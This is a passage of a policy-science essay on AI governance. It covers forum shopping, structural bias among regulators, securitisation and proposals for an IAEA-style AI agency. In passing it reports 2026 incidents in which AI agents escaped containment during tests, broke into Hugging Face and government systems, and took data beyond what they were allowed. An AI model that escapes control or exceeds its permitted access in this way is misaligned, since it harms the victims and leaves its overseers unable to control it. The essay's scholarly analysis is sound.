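Combining the two measures gives four types of regime complex, though real ones lie somewhere between the extremes.

| Structure | Example | Rule conflict and forum shopping | Compliance | Expected strategy of the dissatisfied |
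|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, different jobs | Financial regulation | Little of either | High | Argue inside existing institutions |
| Hierarchy, similar jobs | Peacekeeping | Some, limited by the leading institution | Medium | Mostly regime shifting |
| No hierarchy, different jobs | Climate change | Little shopping, but nobody to settle conflicts | Medium | Mostly regime creation |
| No hierarchy, similar jobs | Plant genetic resources | Most of both | Low | Regime shifting and regime creation |

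In finance, more than twenty bodies write standards for banks, securities markets, accountants and others, under the general oversight of the Financial Stability Board. Emerging economies have complained about their lack of influence, but they have not founded rival standard-setters. Climate policy has a central treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, but also dozens of other institutions and hundreds of private initiatives. Most of these have narrow tasks, and the Convention has no general authority over them. Governments dissatisfied with one institution have often started another, and cuts in emissions have been uneven.

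These examples fit the theory, but they don't prove that structure caused the results. Cutting emissions is expensive, and governments might have done it just as unevenly under a single strong institution. The scholars who developed the framework and their colleagues tested it on eight regime complexes and found that most behaved as expected. Lending to euro-area governments in crisis was an exception. The lenders did similar jobs and had no clear hierarchy, but compliance was better than expected because governments made the lenders work together.

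### Where AI belongs

In their mapping studies, Tallberg and colleagues and Geith and co-authors found no central institution and little division of labour. International bodies that write AI rules and principles therefore belong in the bottom row of the table. If the theory is right, governments are likely to pick whichever body suits them, comply weakly, move issues between institutions and create new ones.

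The bodies that respond to harms belong one row higher, because their jobs differ more clearly. We would therefore expect several of them to work on the same incident under different labels, with little switching between them and nobody to settle conflicts. We would also expect people who find these bodies inadequate to ask for new institutions.

The top row fits the EU best, because a common court and legislature stand above bodies with separate tasks. We would expect dissatisfied companies there to try to change the rules from inside, and they have. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold report in *AI regulation* that European companies pointed to international competition to make the AI Act friendlier to them while legislators were drafting it.

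The theorists also suspect that complexes without hierarchy or a division of labour are unstable. Over time, one institution may come to dominate, or each may specialise. The bodies working on AI show some signs of specialising. The UN Panel assesses the science, the OECD records incidents and a network of institutes compares tests. But none of them has exclusive rights to its task, and the Panel has existed for little more than a year.

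### A choice among three forums

An individual complainant can compare forums with a simple formula. Let *a* be the chance that a forum accepts the complaint, *s* the chance of success if it does, *v* the value of the remedy and *c* the cost of trying:

expected value = a × s × v − c

This example is invented. A freelance programmer in Lyon kept her home address and her product's source code on the hosting company's servers, and the escaped agent copied both. She could accuse the hosting company of failing to protect her personal data, or the Californian developer of taking her trade secrets.

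| Label | Forum | Acceptance | Success | Remedy (€) | Cost (€) | Expected value (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach | French data protection authority | 90% | 50% | 2,000 | 100 | 800 |
| Personal data breach | US consumer agency | 5% | 60% | 3,000 | 50 | 40 |
| Personal data breach | French civil court | 80% | 40% | 5,000 | 4,000 | −2,400 |
| Theft of trade secrets | French data protection authority | 0% | – | – | 100 | −100 |
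| Theft of trade secrets | US consumer agency | 2% | 50% | 3,000 | 50 | −20 |
| Theft of trade secrets | French civil court | 50% | 30% | 60,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

If she calls it a data breach, the data protection authority is her best choice, because it must handle her complaint and complaining takes little more than her time. If she calls it theft of trade secrets, the authority has no power to help, so the court is her best choice. She is less likely to win a trade secrets claim than a data claim, partly because the court might decline to hear a case against a Californian company, but compensation for lost sales would be far larger than for a leaked address.

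She may be able to use both labels. If the authority investigates first and its findings raise her chance of winning the trade secrets case from 30 to 40 per cent, the expected value of that lawsuit rises from 5,000 to 8,000 euros. Going to a weak forum first can therefore be worthwhile if it produces evidence for a stronger one.

Busch's point about future cases can also change the answer. Suppose a campaign group pays for her data protection lawsuit, and winning would be worth another 12,000 euros to the group in later cases. The expected value becomes 0.8 × 0.4 × 17,000 − 4,000, or 1,440 euros. The group would then prefer the court to the data protection authority, although the programmer on her own would not.

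An average also doesn't show how much she could lose. In the trade secrets case, she has an 85 per cent chance of spending 4,000 euros and getting nothing. A freelancer might not be able to afford that loss even once, though a large company could afford to bring many such cases.

### Is China's new organisation a challenger?

The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai is a new institution, but it is less clear whether it is a competitive one. Morse and Keohane's first condition is hard to apply because AI has no central institution to challenge. The best candidates for that role are the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and China belongs to neither.

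Their second condition, a dissatisfied coalition, is easier to meet because many of the founders had no seat in the Western-led bodies. The third condition is that the rules conflict, and so far there are few rules to compare. An organisation that trains officials and shares computing power could work alongside the OECD without contradicting any of its principles. If the organisation began issuing its own standards for safe models, and members accepted those instead of stricter ones, it would become a competitor.

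The new organisation therefore fits the theory, but it is only weak evidence for it. In a field with no hierarchy and many similar institutions, the theory allows for both regime shifting and regime creation, so almost any move by China would have fitted.

The idea that such challenges lead to accommodation is also hard to test here. The UN General Assembly created its Panel and Dialogue, both open to every country, a month after China proposed the organisation. But governments had already committed to both UN bodies in 2024, so the timing doesn't show that the Assembly was responding to China.

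An earlier dispute is better evidence that governments move AI issues to another forum when one is blocked. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. As Cihon and colleagues recount, the United States vetoed it in the G7, the group of large rich democracies, and the negotiations moved to the OECD. Canada and France also changed their proposal, and the negotiations led in 2020 to the Global Partnership on AI, which the United States joined.

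### Which level of government do companies prefer?

Companies choose among governments too. Lancieri and colleagues model this as a game in steps. A government first regulates an activity at home. A company then complies, leaves the market, or evades the rule by moving the activity abroad while still serving customers in that country. The government can tolerate the evasion or extend its law to conduct abroad. In the international version, companies can also persuade another government to keep its rules light, for example by bringing it jobs and exports.

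Their example of evasion is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law has a broad exception for fair use, and also offered the service in Europe. An AI developer could similarly train a model in a country with lenient rules. Tshilidzi Marwala warns in *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026) that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to places with fewer restrictions. The warning is plausible, but he gives no example of a developer that has done this.

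Moving is also less useful if the rules depend on where a product is sold. The AI Act covers providers that sell models in the EU wherever they are based, so a developer would have to give up European customers to escape it. Some companies have partly done so. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a new model that could process images, and complained that regulators there were unpredictable.

A company can instead choose its regulator in advance by deciding where to put its European office. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT. In February 2024 OpenAI made an Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, which made Ireland's regulator its main one under EU rules. OpenAI may have had other reasons for choosing Dublin, as many technology companies have offices there. The AI Act leaves less room for such choices because the Commission enforces the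 rules on general-purpose models itself.

In the United States, the choice is mostly between the federal government and the states. Lancieri and colleagues expect large companies to lobby for common rules when adapting a product to each jurisdiction would be costly. This gives frontier AI developers a reason to prefer federal law, since training a separate model for every state would be impractical.

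Another reason is that federal rules may be weaker, or may never be adopted. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should deal with frontier safety, and the governor vetoed it. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto to pressure from technology companies, which had warned that California would fall behind in the innovation race. The governor's stated reason was that the bill covered models based on their size rather than on how risky their use was.

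Many companies prefer federal rules, but not all do. Anthropic said that the benefits of the amended 2024 bill probably outweighed its costs, and a year later it supported the frontier AI law that California enacted. A company that already follows strict safety practices may gain if a state imposes them on its competitors.

A single federal law would currently give AI companies rules that are both uniform and weak, so it is difficult to tell which they want. American carmakers faced a similar choice in the 1960s. They resisted federal limits on exhaust fumes until states started writing their own, then supported national limits that overrode the states, with an exception for California. They seem to have wanted uniform rules enough to accept some regulation. AI companies may have to choose between uniform rules and weak ones after January, if a Democratic Congress offers them a single federal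 law stricter than California's.

### Did anyone go shopping in 2026?

The inquiries into OpenAI and Grok mostly fit the prediction for bodies with different jobs. Agencies worked in parallel under separate labels, with little sign that anyone moved a case from one regulator to another. The clearest attempt at forum shopping was by a company, xAI, which used its terms of service to sue Ashley St. Clair in Texas. Such terms let a company choose the court before a dispute arises.

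Regulators chose among legal grounds more than among forums. California's attorney general chose unfair competition and public nuisance, which do not require him to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in. By December the European Commission could use more than one law against undressing apps, and it began with the Digital Services Act.

Events also matched the prediction that dissatisfied people would demand new institutions. Within a few months, the American president created the Super Intelligence Force, a British parliamentary committee asked for a single AI regulator, and the UN Secretary-General called for a new framework. But politicians often announce new bodies after a scandal, including in fields with a clear hierarchy, so this is only modest support for the theory.

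Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, found that the hardest trade disputes end up at the WTO while governments settle easier ones elsewhere, partly because WTO rules limit the use of threats outside the organization. This finding does not carry over to AI, which has no institution with such rules. The United States and China took one of the hardest subjects, incidents that could threaten national security, to a private bilateral channel.

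### Who really has a choice

The theory describes states that can choose among institutions, but a national regulator is itself one of the forums. The British privacy regulator, for example, could decide only whether to open a case about Grok and which of its powers to use, even if a criminal court would have suited the matter better. To explain that decision, we need to know about its budget, its other cases and how much credit it expects to get for acting, which the measures of hierarchy and differentiation do not capture.

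Victims often have even less choice, and those who do not know about an intrusion have none. In the worked example, the programmer had two labels and three forums because she lived in France and had lost two kinds of property. If someone in a country with no data protection authority lost only a private photograph, most of the table would be empty.

Companies often decide who hears about an incident first, a choice that the theory largely overlooks. OpenAI, for example, briefed the European Commission before its first incident became public, but took a month to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. Whichever body hears first can start work before the others know about the incident. Companies also choose which rule-writing bodies to spend time on. Cihon and colleagues noted that leading firms had representatives in the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN meetings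 the same priority.

Even among states, some have more power to choose a forum than others. Citing earlier research by Braithwaite and Drahos, Cihon and colleagues say that the United States led most successful examples of forum shifting. That research dates from 2000, before China had founded any major international institution, so it may understate what other large powers can do now. It also doesn't show that only powerful states try forum shifting. Weaker states and campaigners try it too, and sometimes succeed. Poor countries, for example, made progress on access to medicines after they raised the issue of patents in health and human rights bodies.

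In the best-known case, campaigners against landmines and sympathetic governments, including Canada's, gave up on UN weapons talks in which any one state could block a decision. They negotiated their own treaty, which governments signed in Ottawa in 1997. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left. Cihon and colleagues report that campaigners against autonomous weapons threatened to leave the same talks for the same reason. In 2023 the UN General Assembly also took up autonomous weapons. No state has a veto there, but the Assembly cannot impose a ban.

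For frontier AI, the Ottawa route would probably produce a treaty without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. The landmine treaty still did a lot of good in the countries that joined, because they destroyed their own stocks and cleared their own land. If the members of an AI treaty had few developers, they would have less to restrict at home. They would have to use access to their markets to influence foreign developers, as the EU does, and most of their markets are much smaller than the EU's.

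## Does the choice of forum bias the outcome?

Campaigners left the UN's weapons talks and raised medicine patents in health bodies, presumably because they expected different forums to reach different results. Results may differ because each specialised regime tends to favour particular interests. Another explanation is that powerful states gain from having many separate regimes, whichever interests each one favours.

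### Predictable results from open-ended law

The first explanation comes from *The politics of international law*, a 2009 essay by Martti Koskenniemi, who led the International Law Commission's 2006 study of conflicting treaties. The essay revised his argument from twenty years earlier that lawyers can make a respectable legal case for either side of almost any international dispute.

Critical Legal Thinking, a website on legal theory, describes the dilemma behind the earlier argument. If a rule binds a state only because the state accepts it, the state can escape by changing its mind. If the rule binds the state whatever it wants, somebody has to explain where the rule came from. Lawyers can always answer an argument based on consent with one that doesn't depend on it, and vice versa. For example, Britain doubts that states have a duty of due diligence online. If an AI agent attacked another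 country's hospitals, that country's government could reply that the duty follows from sovereignty and does not depend on Britain's opinion, and legal reasoning alone would not settle the dispute.

Experienced lawyers can usually predict how an institution will decide a case. In 2009 Koskenniemi attributed this to structural bias, meaning that each institution has settled preferences that determine which of the available arguments normally wins. He thinks governments create specialised institutions to change results, and that lawyers take their cases where they expect a sympathetic hearing.

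Koskenniemi's main example is a ship carrying hazardous chemicals. Trade lawyers would look at the commercial agreements between the countries, transport lawyers at the contract for the voyage, and environmental lawyers at the cargo and the waters the ship crosses. Specialists in the law of the sea would ask what powers the coastal state has. Chemicals experts would start from industry best practice, and human rights lawyers from the danger to the crew and people living near the port. Koskenniemi considers none of these descriptions truer than the others. Under each, different experts are involved and some of the people affected get less attention. So people who want a particular result try to get everyone to describe the problem in the language of the experts most likely to deliver it, which he calls the politics of redefinition.

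He qualified this by noting that experts within a field disagree about as much as citizens of the same country do. In a development project, for example, one human rights lawyer may defend indigenous people's private property while another wants cooperatives with state support. He also noted that campaigners can get an institution to use human rights vocabulary in its documents and hire some human rights experts without changing its decisions.

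Koskenniemi conceded in a footnote that scholars had mostly presumed the trade regime's biases and rarely demonstrated them rigorously. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, has since provided some evidence. In 2015 it counted 44 attempts by governments to defend a measure under the general exceptions in WTO agreements, which cover aims such as health and conservation. Only one had succeeded, in a case about France's asbestos ban. On that record, Chile's chances of defending its swordfish ban at the WTO were worse than the wording of the exception suggests. But the count covers only disputes that reached a ruling, and countries are unlikely to challenge a health measure if they expect to lose.

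### Institutions or the people in them?

*The Puzzle of Freedom* (2025), a chapter on international courts, objects that a strong version of structural bias leaves judges with almost no freedom, because it assumes that the institution dictates every judgment, as people once believed the law did. The chapter looks instead at the professionals around each court, including judges, clerks, regular lawyers and academics. They meet constantly, move between each other's jobs and come to share a sense of which arguments are acceptable. This shared sense makes results predictable, but the same people can also debate and change it.

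If an institution's bias comes from its purpose rather than its people, new leaders should make little difference. The Federal Trade Commission reversed its position on Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, under a new chair, although the statute and the facts were the same. This is evidence that the bias comes from the people. A court with long-serving judges and a large body of past decisions would probably change more slowly than an agency whose leaders the president appoints.

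Iain Scobbie makes a different objection in *On the road to Avila?*, arguing that people can use the same legal tool for opposite purposes without trying to change it. An extremist and a liberal critic can both rely on free speech. He also warns that taking a practice to court can make it look legitimate. Human rights groups asked Israel's high court to declare targeted killings unlawful, but in 2006 it ruled that some were lawful. California's case against OpenAI carries a similar risk. If a judge found the company's safeguards reasonable, other developers could adopt them and cite the ruling after their own agents escaped.

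### Do powerful states gain from fragmentation?

In *The Empire's New Clothes*, Benvenisti and Downs (2007) focus more on who benefits from the large number of regimes than on what each regime favours. They argue that powerful states gain in three ways.

The first concerns bargaining. Weaker states are numerous and want different things, so they rarely agree on any single issue. In a national parliament, groups like this trade votes across issues. Suppose three small states each want a different AI rule: one wants access to computing power, another wants incident reporting and the third wants compensation for victims. Each rule is worth 10 to the state that wants it and costs each of the others 2. If three separate forums each vote on one rule, every proposal loses by two votes to one. If one assembly votes on all three as a package, each state gains

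10 − 2 − 2 = 6

and the package passes unanimously. A system of narrow, single-issue treaties makes such deals much harder.

The second advantage is that a powerful state can leave a forum, or threaten to leave, and move to a more sympathetic one. In their abstract, Benvenisti and Downs put more weight on a related effect: unclear boundaries make it much harder for courts and international organisations to reintegrate the system. The third advantage is that a fragmented system looks like an accident of history, so nobody blames the powerful states for its failures.

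According to Benvenisti and Downs, powerful states, and the United States in particular, keep the system fragmented through four strategies:

- They prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones.
- They negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings.
- They avoid creating officials or judges with much independent authority.
- They create or move to another forum when the existing one becomes too responsive to weaker states.

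Benvenisti and Downs do not claim that all fragmentation is deliberate. The victorious powers of the Second World War had separate ministries for finance, labour and communications, so they naturally created separate international bodies. But the great powers did nothing to make the specialised agencies coordinate through the UN's Economic and Social Council, as the UN Charter required. Weaker states, and the judges and officials of international bodies, sometimes resist fragmentation by linking agreements or strengthening tribunals.

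All four strategies are recognisable in AI governance. Governments have discussed frontier AI at separate summits, including Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. The UN's scientific panel has no investigative powers. The United States told the Security Council not to build a global regulatory scheme, and took the subject of dangerous incidents to a private channel with China.

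There is less evidence that powerful states designed the result. The General Assembly, where developing countries have a large majority, gave the UN panel its weak mandate, and the UN's annual Dialogue covers many issues at once. China is also a powerful state, but its new organisation in Shanghai is open to the kind of countries that Benvenisti and Downs expect fragmentation to exclude. Founding it could still be a strategy, since a dominant founder may find a new organisation easier to influence than the UN.

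Powerful states don't always get what they want from narrow talks either. In a later essay, Benvenisti described the negotiations over two large trade agreements, one transatlantic and one transpacific, as a "divide and conquer" strategy that used secrecy to keep affected groups out. The Atlantic talks stalled, and in 2017 the United States pulled out of the Pacific agreement it had helped to write.

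Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, reached a similar conclusion in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009), but his argument does not require that anyone planned the result. A single well-known rule can restrain even a powerful state because everyone can see when the state breaks it. With many overlapping rules, the state can usually point to one it has obeyed. Following them all also takes lawyers and technical staff, and rich states have more of both. Drezner argued that, beyond some point, adding institutions makes results depend more on power and less on rules.

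The staffing part of his argument applies well to AI, because a small country with two officials working on the subject cannot keep up with the UN panel and Dialogue, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the UN's new cyber mechanism and the organisation in Shanghai.

These theories describe a different kind of bias from the one that arises when a shipping dispute goes to environmental lawyers. If Drezner is right, a weak state may be at a disadvantage in every forum, however carefully it labels the dispute. Rajagopal, in *Martti Koskenniemi's From Apology to Utopia*, interprets Koskenniemi's main political point in a similar way, as a claim that the international system as a whole favours some outcomes over others, often to the disadvantage of developing countries.

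### How overlap can help weaker actors

Between 1999 and 2001, two presidents of the International Court of Justice warned the UN General Assembly that new tribunals might give conflicting rulings. They suggested that other courts should be able to ask the ICJ for advice. In 2002 Koskenniemi and Päivi Leino replied that the judges were really worried about losing the privileged position of their court and of traditional diplomatic law. They argued that the new human rights and environmental bodies represented interests the older law had neglected, and they saw fragmentation mostly as a sign that more people with different priorities had found somewhere to express them.

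Two years later, in *Global Governance and Public International Law*, Koskenniemi sounded more concerned and described fragmentation as a set of "hegemonic manoeuvres" in which new institutions present their own preferences as universal. The two views are compatible, because a new forum can give a neglected group a voice and then try to make everyone else adopt its priorities.

The best-known evidence that weaker actors can benefit from changing forums is the WTO's 2001 declaration on medicines, from Laurence Helfer's field of intellectual property. The United States responded by changing forums again, negotiating stricter patent rules in separate trade agreements with countries such as Chile and Morocco. Benvenisti and Downs would expect this from a powerful country. The declaration was still useful to countries that had not signed such agreements.

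Robert Keohane and David Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), defended loosely connected institutions for a different reason, which is that governments can use different rules for different parts of a problem and change the rules for one part without renegotiating the rest. This is an important advantage in a field like AI, where a definition based on training computation can become outdated within a few years. Keohane and Victor did not think every complex works well, and they proposed judging each by standards such as coherence, accountability and fairness.

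Institutions in one regime can also draw on the work of another. Anne Peters, a German international lawyer, argued in *The Refinement of International Law* (2017) that courts and treaty bodies have developed ways of taking other regimes into account, and that open conflict between regimes can be healthy because it exposes political choices. In its 2024 judgment against Switzerland over climate policy, the European Court of Human Rights used the findings of the UN's climate scientists and the goals of the Paris Agreement to decide what the right to private life required. A human rights court could use the UN AI panel's reports in a similar way.

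The two sides partly disagree about what to compare fragmentation with. Benvenisti and Downs compare it with a broad forum in which weaker states could trade votes and make binding decisions. No such forum exists for AI at present. Overlap looks much better if the alternative is relying on a regulator that lacks the necessary powers, as when Ofcom could not investigate xAI but Britain's privacy regulator could. Drezner's point about staff and money still applies, because a victim who can choose among five forums may not be able to afford a lawyer for even one.

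### When a problem becomes a security problem

Calling an issue a security matter can loosen the normal rules of politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority claims that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as a state. Securitisation succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the claim, and that audience may then also accept secrecy, emergency powers or other measures it would normally reject.

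Securitisation theory is about what people allow a government to do once they accept that an issue is a security threat. It leaves open whether the danger is real; a pandemic virus, for example, can be both deadly and securitised. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can argue about them openly.

By this standard, governments have tried to securitise frontier AI but have not fully succeeded. France told the Security Council that AI was a matter for the Council, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force treated the agents' intrusions as a national security problem. Neither step had produced emergency powers over developers by early December 2026. Review of Democracy's *The Difficult Target* (2026) notes that people now invoke international law more widely than ever, while states struggle to agree on new treaties. Security language may similarly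 be used widely but have much less effect.

Koskenniemi described a less visible method that could have more lasting results. Reformers leave an old rule in place but argue that recent developments require an exception, and sometimes the exception grows until it becomes the new rule. The AI Act's exclusion for systems used exclusively for national security is narrow, but governments would have a reason to interpret it broadly if they saw most frontier AI as a security matter.

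### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes in 2025. On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

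Kyle said at the same time that the institute's work would not change, which was only partly consistent with its original plans. When the government introduced the institute in 2023, it intended to evaluate dangerous capabilities, loss of control and effects on society, including biased outputs and discrimination. Loss of control remained a stated priority but bias did not, though the institute may never have spent much time on bias. In July 2025 the renamed institute launched a £15 million project to fund research on keeping advanced AI under human control, which is closer to "safety" than to the usual meaning of "security".

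The American statement, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 3 June 2025, announced a larger change, turning the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept the institute's voluntary agreements with developers and would keep testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its new tasks included looking for backdoors and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems, and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Lutnick's statement did not mention the standards for authenticating AI-generated content that the Commerce Department had planned when it announced the original institute in 2023.

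In the American case, the policy changed before the name did. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. In March, *Wired* reported that the institute's parent agency had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from its instructions to outside researchers. The institute was renamed almost three months after that report, so the new name cannot have caused those changes.

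The British case is harder to judge because the government announced the name and the priorities together, three days after declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. If Kyle was right that the work stayed the same, the name had little immediate effect. The government may have wanted to show Washington that it shared the new administration's priorities, but the official statement does not give that reason.

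A new name can still affect which staff apply for jobs and which ministries offer money, but it is too early to measure these effects. The word "security" has already proved flexible. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The centre thus treated political slant from a rival country as a security matter, while the other institute had just removed bias from its priorities. This supports Koskenniemi's view that a label brings in certain experts without determining their conclusions.

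### What each forum would be expected to favour

If structural bias exists in AI governance, we should be able to predict it from each forum's purpose, its powers and who can bring a case. The table lists these predictions for three kinds of forum. Platform regulators such as Ofcom do not exactly match any of the three, but they are closest to consumer agencies because they supervise how a company runs its service.

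| Forum | Whose injury counts most | How public the evidence is | Usual remedy | Who gets little help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security bodies and prosecutors | The state, public systems and critical infrastructure | Mostly secret, unless a case reaches trial | Containment, restrictions, prosecution | Individuals with small or private injuries; foreign victims |
| Consumer agencies | Customers who lost money or whom a company misled | Confidential during an inquiry, public once there is a lawsuit or settlement | Orders to change practices, penalties, some refunds | People who never used the product |
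| Human rights and data protection bodies | Identifiable people whose privacy or dignity suffered | Confidential inquiries, then published decisions with reasons | Findings of a violation, orders on data, compensation | Firms that lost only secrets or money; the public at large |

The agent intrusions and the Grok images allow only a rough first check, because we already knew both cases when we drew up the table.

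### Whose injury counted

The security prediction fits the two governments' behaviour fairly well. The Super Intelligence Force demanded incident reports after Anthropic's model sent visa applications to the State Department, and Australia ordered its urgent review after an attack on a government portal. But Senator Hawley also spoke of public safety, and his inquiry was about a break-in at a private company.

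The consumer prediction is only half right. The Federal Trade Commission's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic covered marketing materials and privacy policies, as expected. California's attorney general went further, with a public nuisance claim about danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users in general, most of whom are not complaining as OpenAI's customers. His office enforces several kinds of law, so he was less confined to consumers' injuries than a specialised agency would have been.

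Data protection bodies did cover people whom other bodies missed. The British and Irish privacy regulators can examine any picture of a recognisable person that Grok altered, including one that shows the person in a bikini. The EU's new ban on undressing tools probably does not cover bikini images. No data protection body is known to have acted over the break-in at Hugging Face. We would expect this from the table if the agents took no personal data, but there may be an inquiry that has not become public.

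### Who learned what had happened

Australia's government accepted its review's recommendations but did not publish the findings, which matches the prediction about security bodies. However, an Australian parliamentary committee publicly questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer about the same breach. The Senate subcommittee also held a hearing. How much the public learned seems to depend more on whether a government department or an elected chamber handled the matter than on whether people called it "security".

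California's lawsuit supports the prediction about consumer forums, because it revealed that OpenAI had lost control of its agents far more often than the company had publicly reported. But one of the most detailed public accounts of the agents' behaviour came from METR and Redwood Research, which are not forums and could examine the evidence only because OpenAI gave them access.

In the Grok case, prosecutors and regulators have released few of X's internal documents. Human rights and data protection bodies will probably publish more of their reasoning than prosecutors do, but none had reached a decision by early December.

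### Remedies and the people without one

Indonesia is the clearest case where the table fails. Its digital minister defended the block on Grok in the language of human rights, which belongs in the third row, but blocking a service is closer to the restrictions in the first. She used the power her ministry had. A human rights court hearing the same complaint could not have blocked the service itself, and might have ordered compensation years later. In this case, the forum's powers predict the result much better than the official's words.

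The prediction about individuals also fails for French prosecutors, because victims in France can claim damages within a criminal case. An intelligence agency would have no similar way to compensate the women in Grok's pictures. Security agencies and criminal courts therefore belong in separate rows, at least in countries that allow such claims.

California has requested penalties, an end to unsafe practices and the surrender of profits, which closely match the remedies in the table for consumer forums. The penalties would go to public funds. Hugging Face would have to bring its own lawsuit to seek compensation, as would a foreign company in the same position.

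The first practical result came when X itself restricted Grok. Many forums were pressing the company at the time, so it would be hard to attribute the restrictions to the bias of any one of them.

### Bias or sorting?

Even if every prediction had been correct, the forums might not be biased in how they decide. Different people choose different forums before any forum decides, and that alone can produce the predicted pattern.

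Suppose 50 people complain that an AI product lost them money and another 50 that it exposed their private data. A consumer agency and a data protection authority each uphold 60 per cent of the complaints they receive, whatever the subject. Of the complaints about money, 40 go to the consumer agency and 10 to the data protection authority. The split is reversed for the privacy complaints.

| Forum | Money complaints upheld | Privacy complaints upheld | Share about money |
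|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer agency | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 80% |
| Data protection authority | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 20% |

Both forums treated every complaint alike, upholding 60 per cent of each kind. Comparing these rates is fairer than counting only the successful cases, which would suggest that the first forum cared about money and the second about privacy.

Koskenniemi could reply that the sorting is part of the bias, because people go where they expect sympathy. This reply is reasonable if their expectations come from experience. But expectations can also sustain themselves. If privacy victims avoid the consumer agency because everyone thinks it ignores them, the agency gets no chance to prove them wrong.

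A proper test for forum bias needs several forums to decide the same facts. The Grok inquiries may come close, because Ofcom, the European Commission and two privacy regulators are examining the same product over the same few weeks. Their legal powers differ, so some differences in outcome would be unavoidable. The most informative comparison would be between the British and Irish privacy regulators, which apply very similar law. If they disagreed, the people and politics of each regulator would explain the difference better than their shared role as data protection regulators.

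Even then, the published decisions will be an incomplete sample. A regulator that finds little harm to the people it protects may settle or quietly close its inquiry, and issue formal decisions only when the harm is plain. Anyone reading only those decisions would probably overestimate how strongly the regulator favors the people it protects.

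## Would a single international body govern these harms better?

If each forum tends to favour the people its founders had in mind, a single body responsible for everybody might correct that bias. In 2023 Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders proposed one for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and António Guterres supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that less than a year later the search for a single institution had faded because the problems were too varied and the politics too complicated.

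The idea of a single international body came up again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 21 September 2026, twenty-two signatories, including Germany, Spain and the European Commission, called for global oversight of AI but did not ask for a slowdown. According to Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026), they want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities pass certain thresholds.

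Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, organised the declaration with Norway's prime minister. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Stubb would prefer an agency like the IAEA within the UN, but is open to other arrangements so that nobody rejects the plan just because it is linked to the UN. Days later, Singapore's foreign minister suggested a UN framework convention on AI safety instead (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Framework conventions usually start with general duties and leave stricter rules to later agreements.

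### The case for one body

The simplest argument for a single body is consistency. After a break-in by an AI agent, the victim and the developer may have to report to several authorities, each with its own definitions and deadlines. One international body could set one definition of an incident and one reporting form. If it passed reports to governments immediately, a developer could no longer brief one government weeks before another. Small countries could also keep up with one institution more easily than with several.

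A central body could reconcile rules that work against each other. Cihon and colleagues give the example of hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The ozone treaty encouraged the switch, although hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases. No authority stood above both the ozone and climate regimes, and governments did not agree to phase the gases down until 2016. AI safety has a similar tension, because the September declaration would make testing before release compulsory, but OpenAI's agents escaped during tests. A single authority could both require the tests and set the containment standard for them.

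Supporters also hope that a central body could stand up to large states and companies. Cihon and colleagues point to the WTO, whose rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. But the United States weakened the WTO by blocking new appointments to its appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. So even a strong central institution can depend on the support of its most powerful members.

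### What the proposed agency could do after a break-in

If the institution in the September declaration had existed in the summer of 2026, and the United States had joined, its standards might have prevented some of the escapes. Afterwards, it could have told other governments what to look for in their own systems, and Australia might have learned about the Medicare breach a month earlier. Inspectors with a right to see the logs could also have checked the company's account without its permission.

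The declaration offers less to victims once everyone knows what happened. It does not propose letting the agency fine developers or order compensation. The agency would also convene states when a model's capabilities passed a threshold, rather than when someone suffered harm, so a fairly weak model with a password it should not have could do a lot of damage without triggering a meeting.

The IAEA comparison raises a more serious problem. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, are exempt and admit inspectors only to sites they have offered. An AI agency with the same exemption could require inspections of a laboratory in Finland but not of those in California or Beijing.

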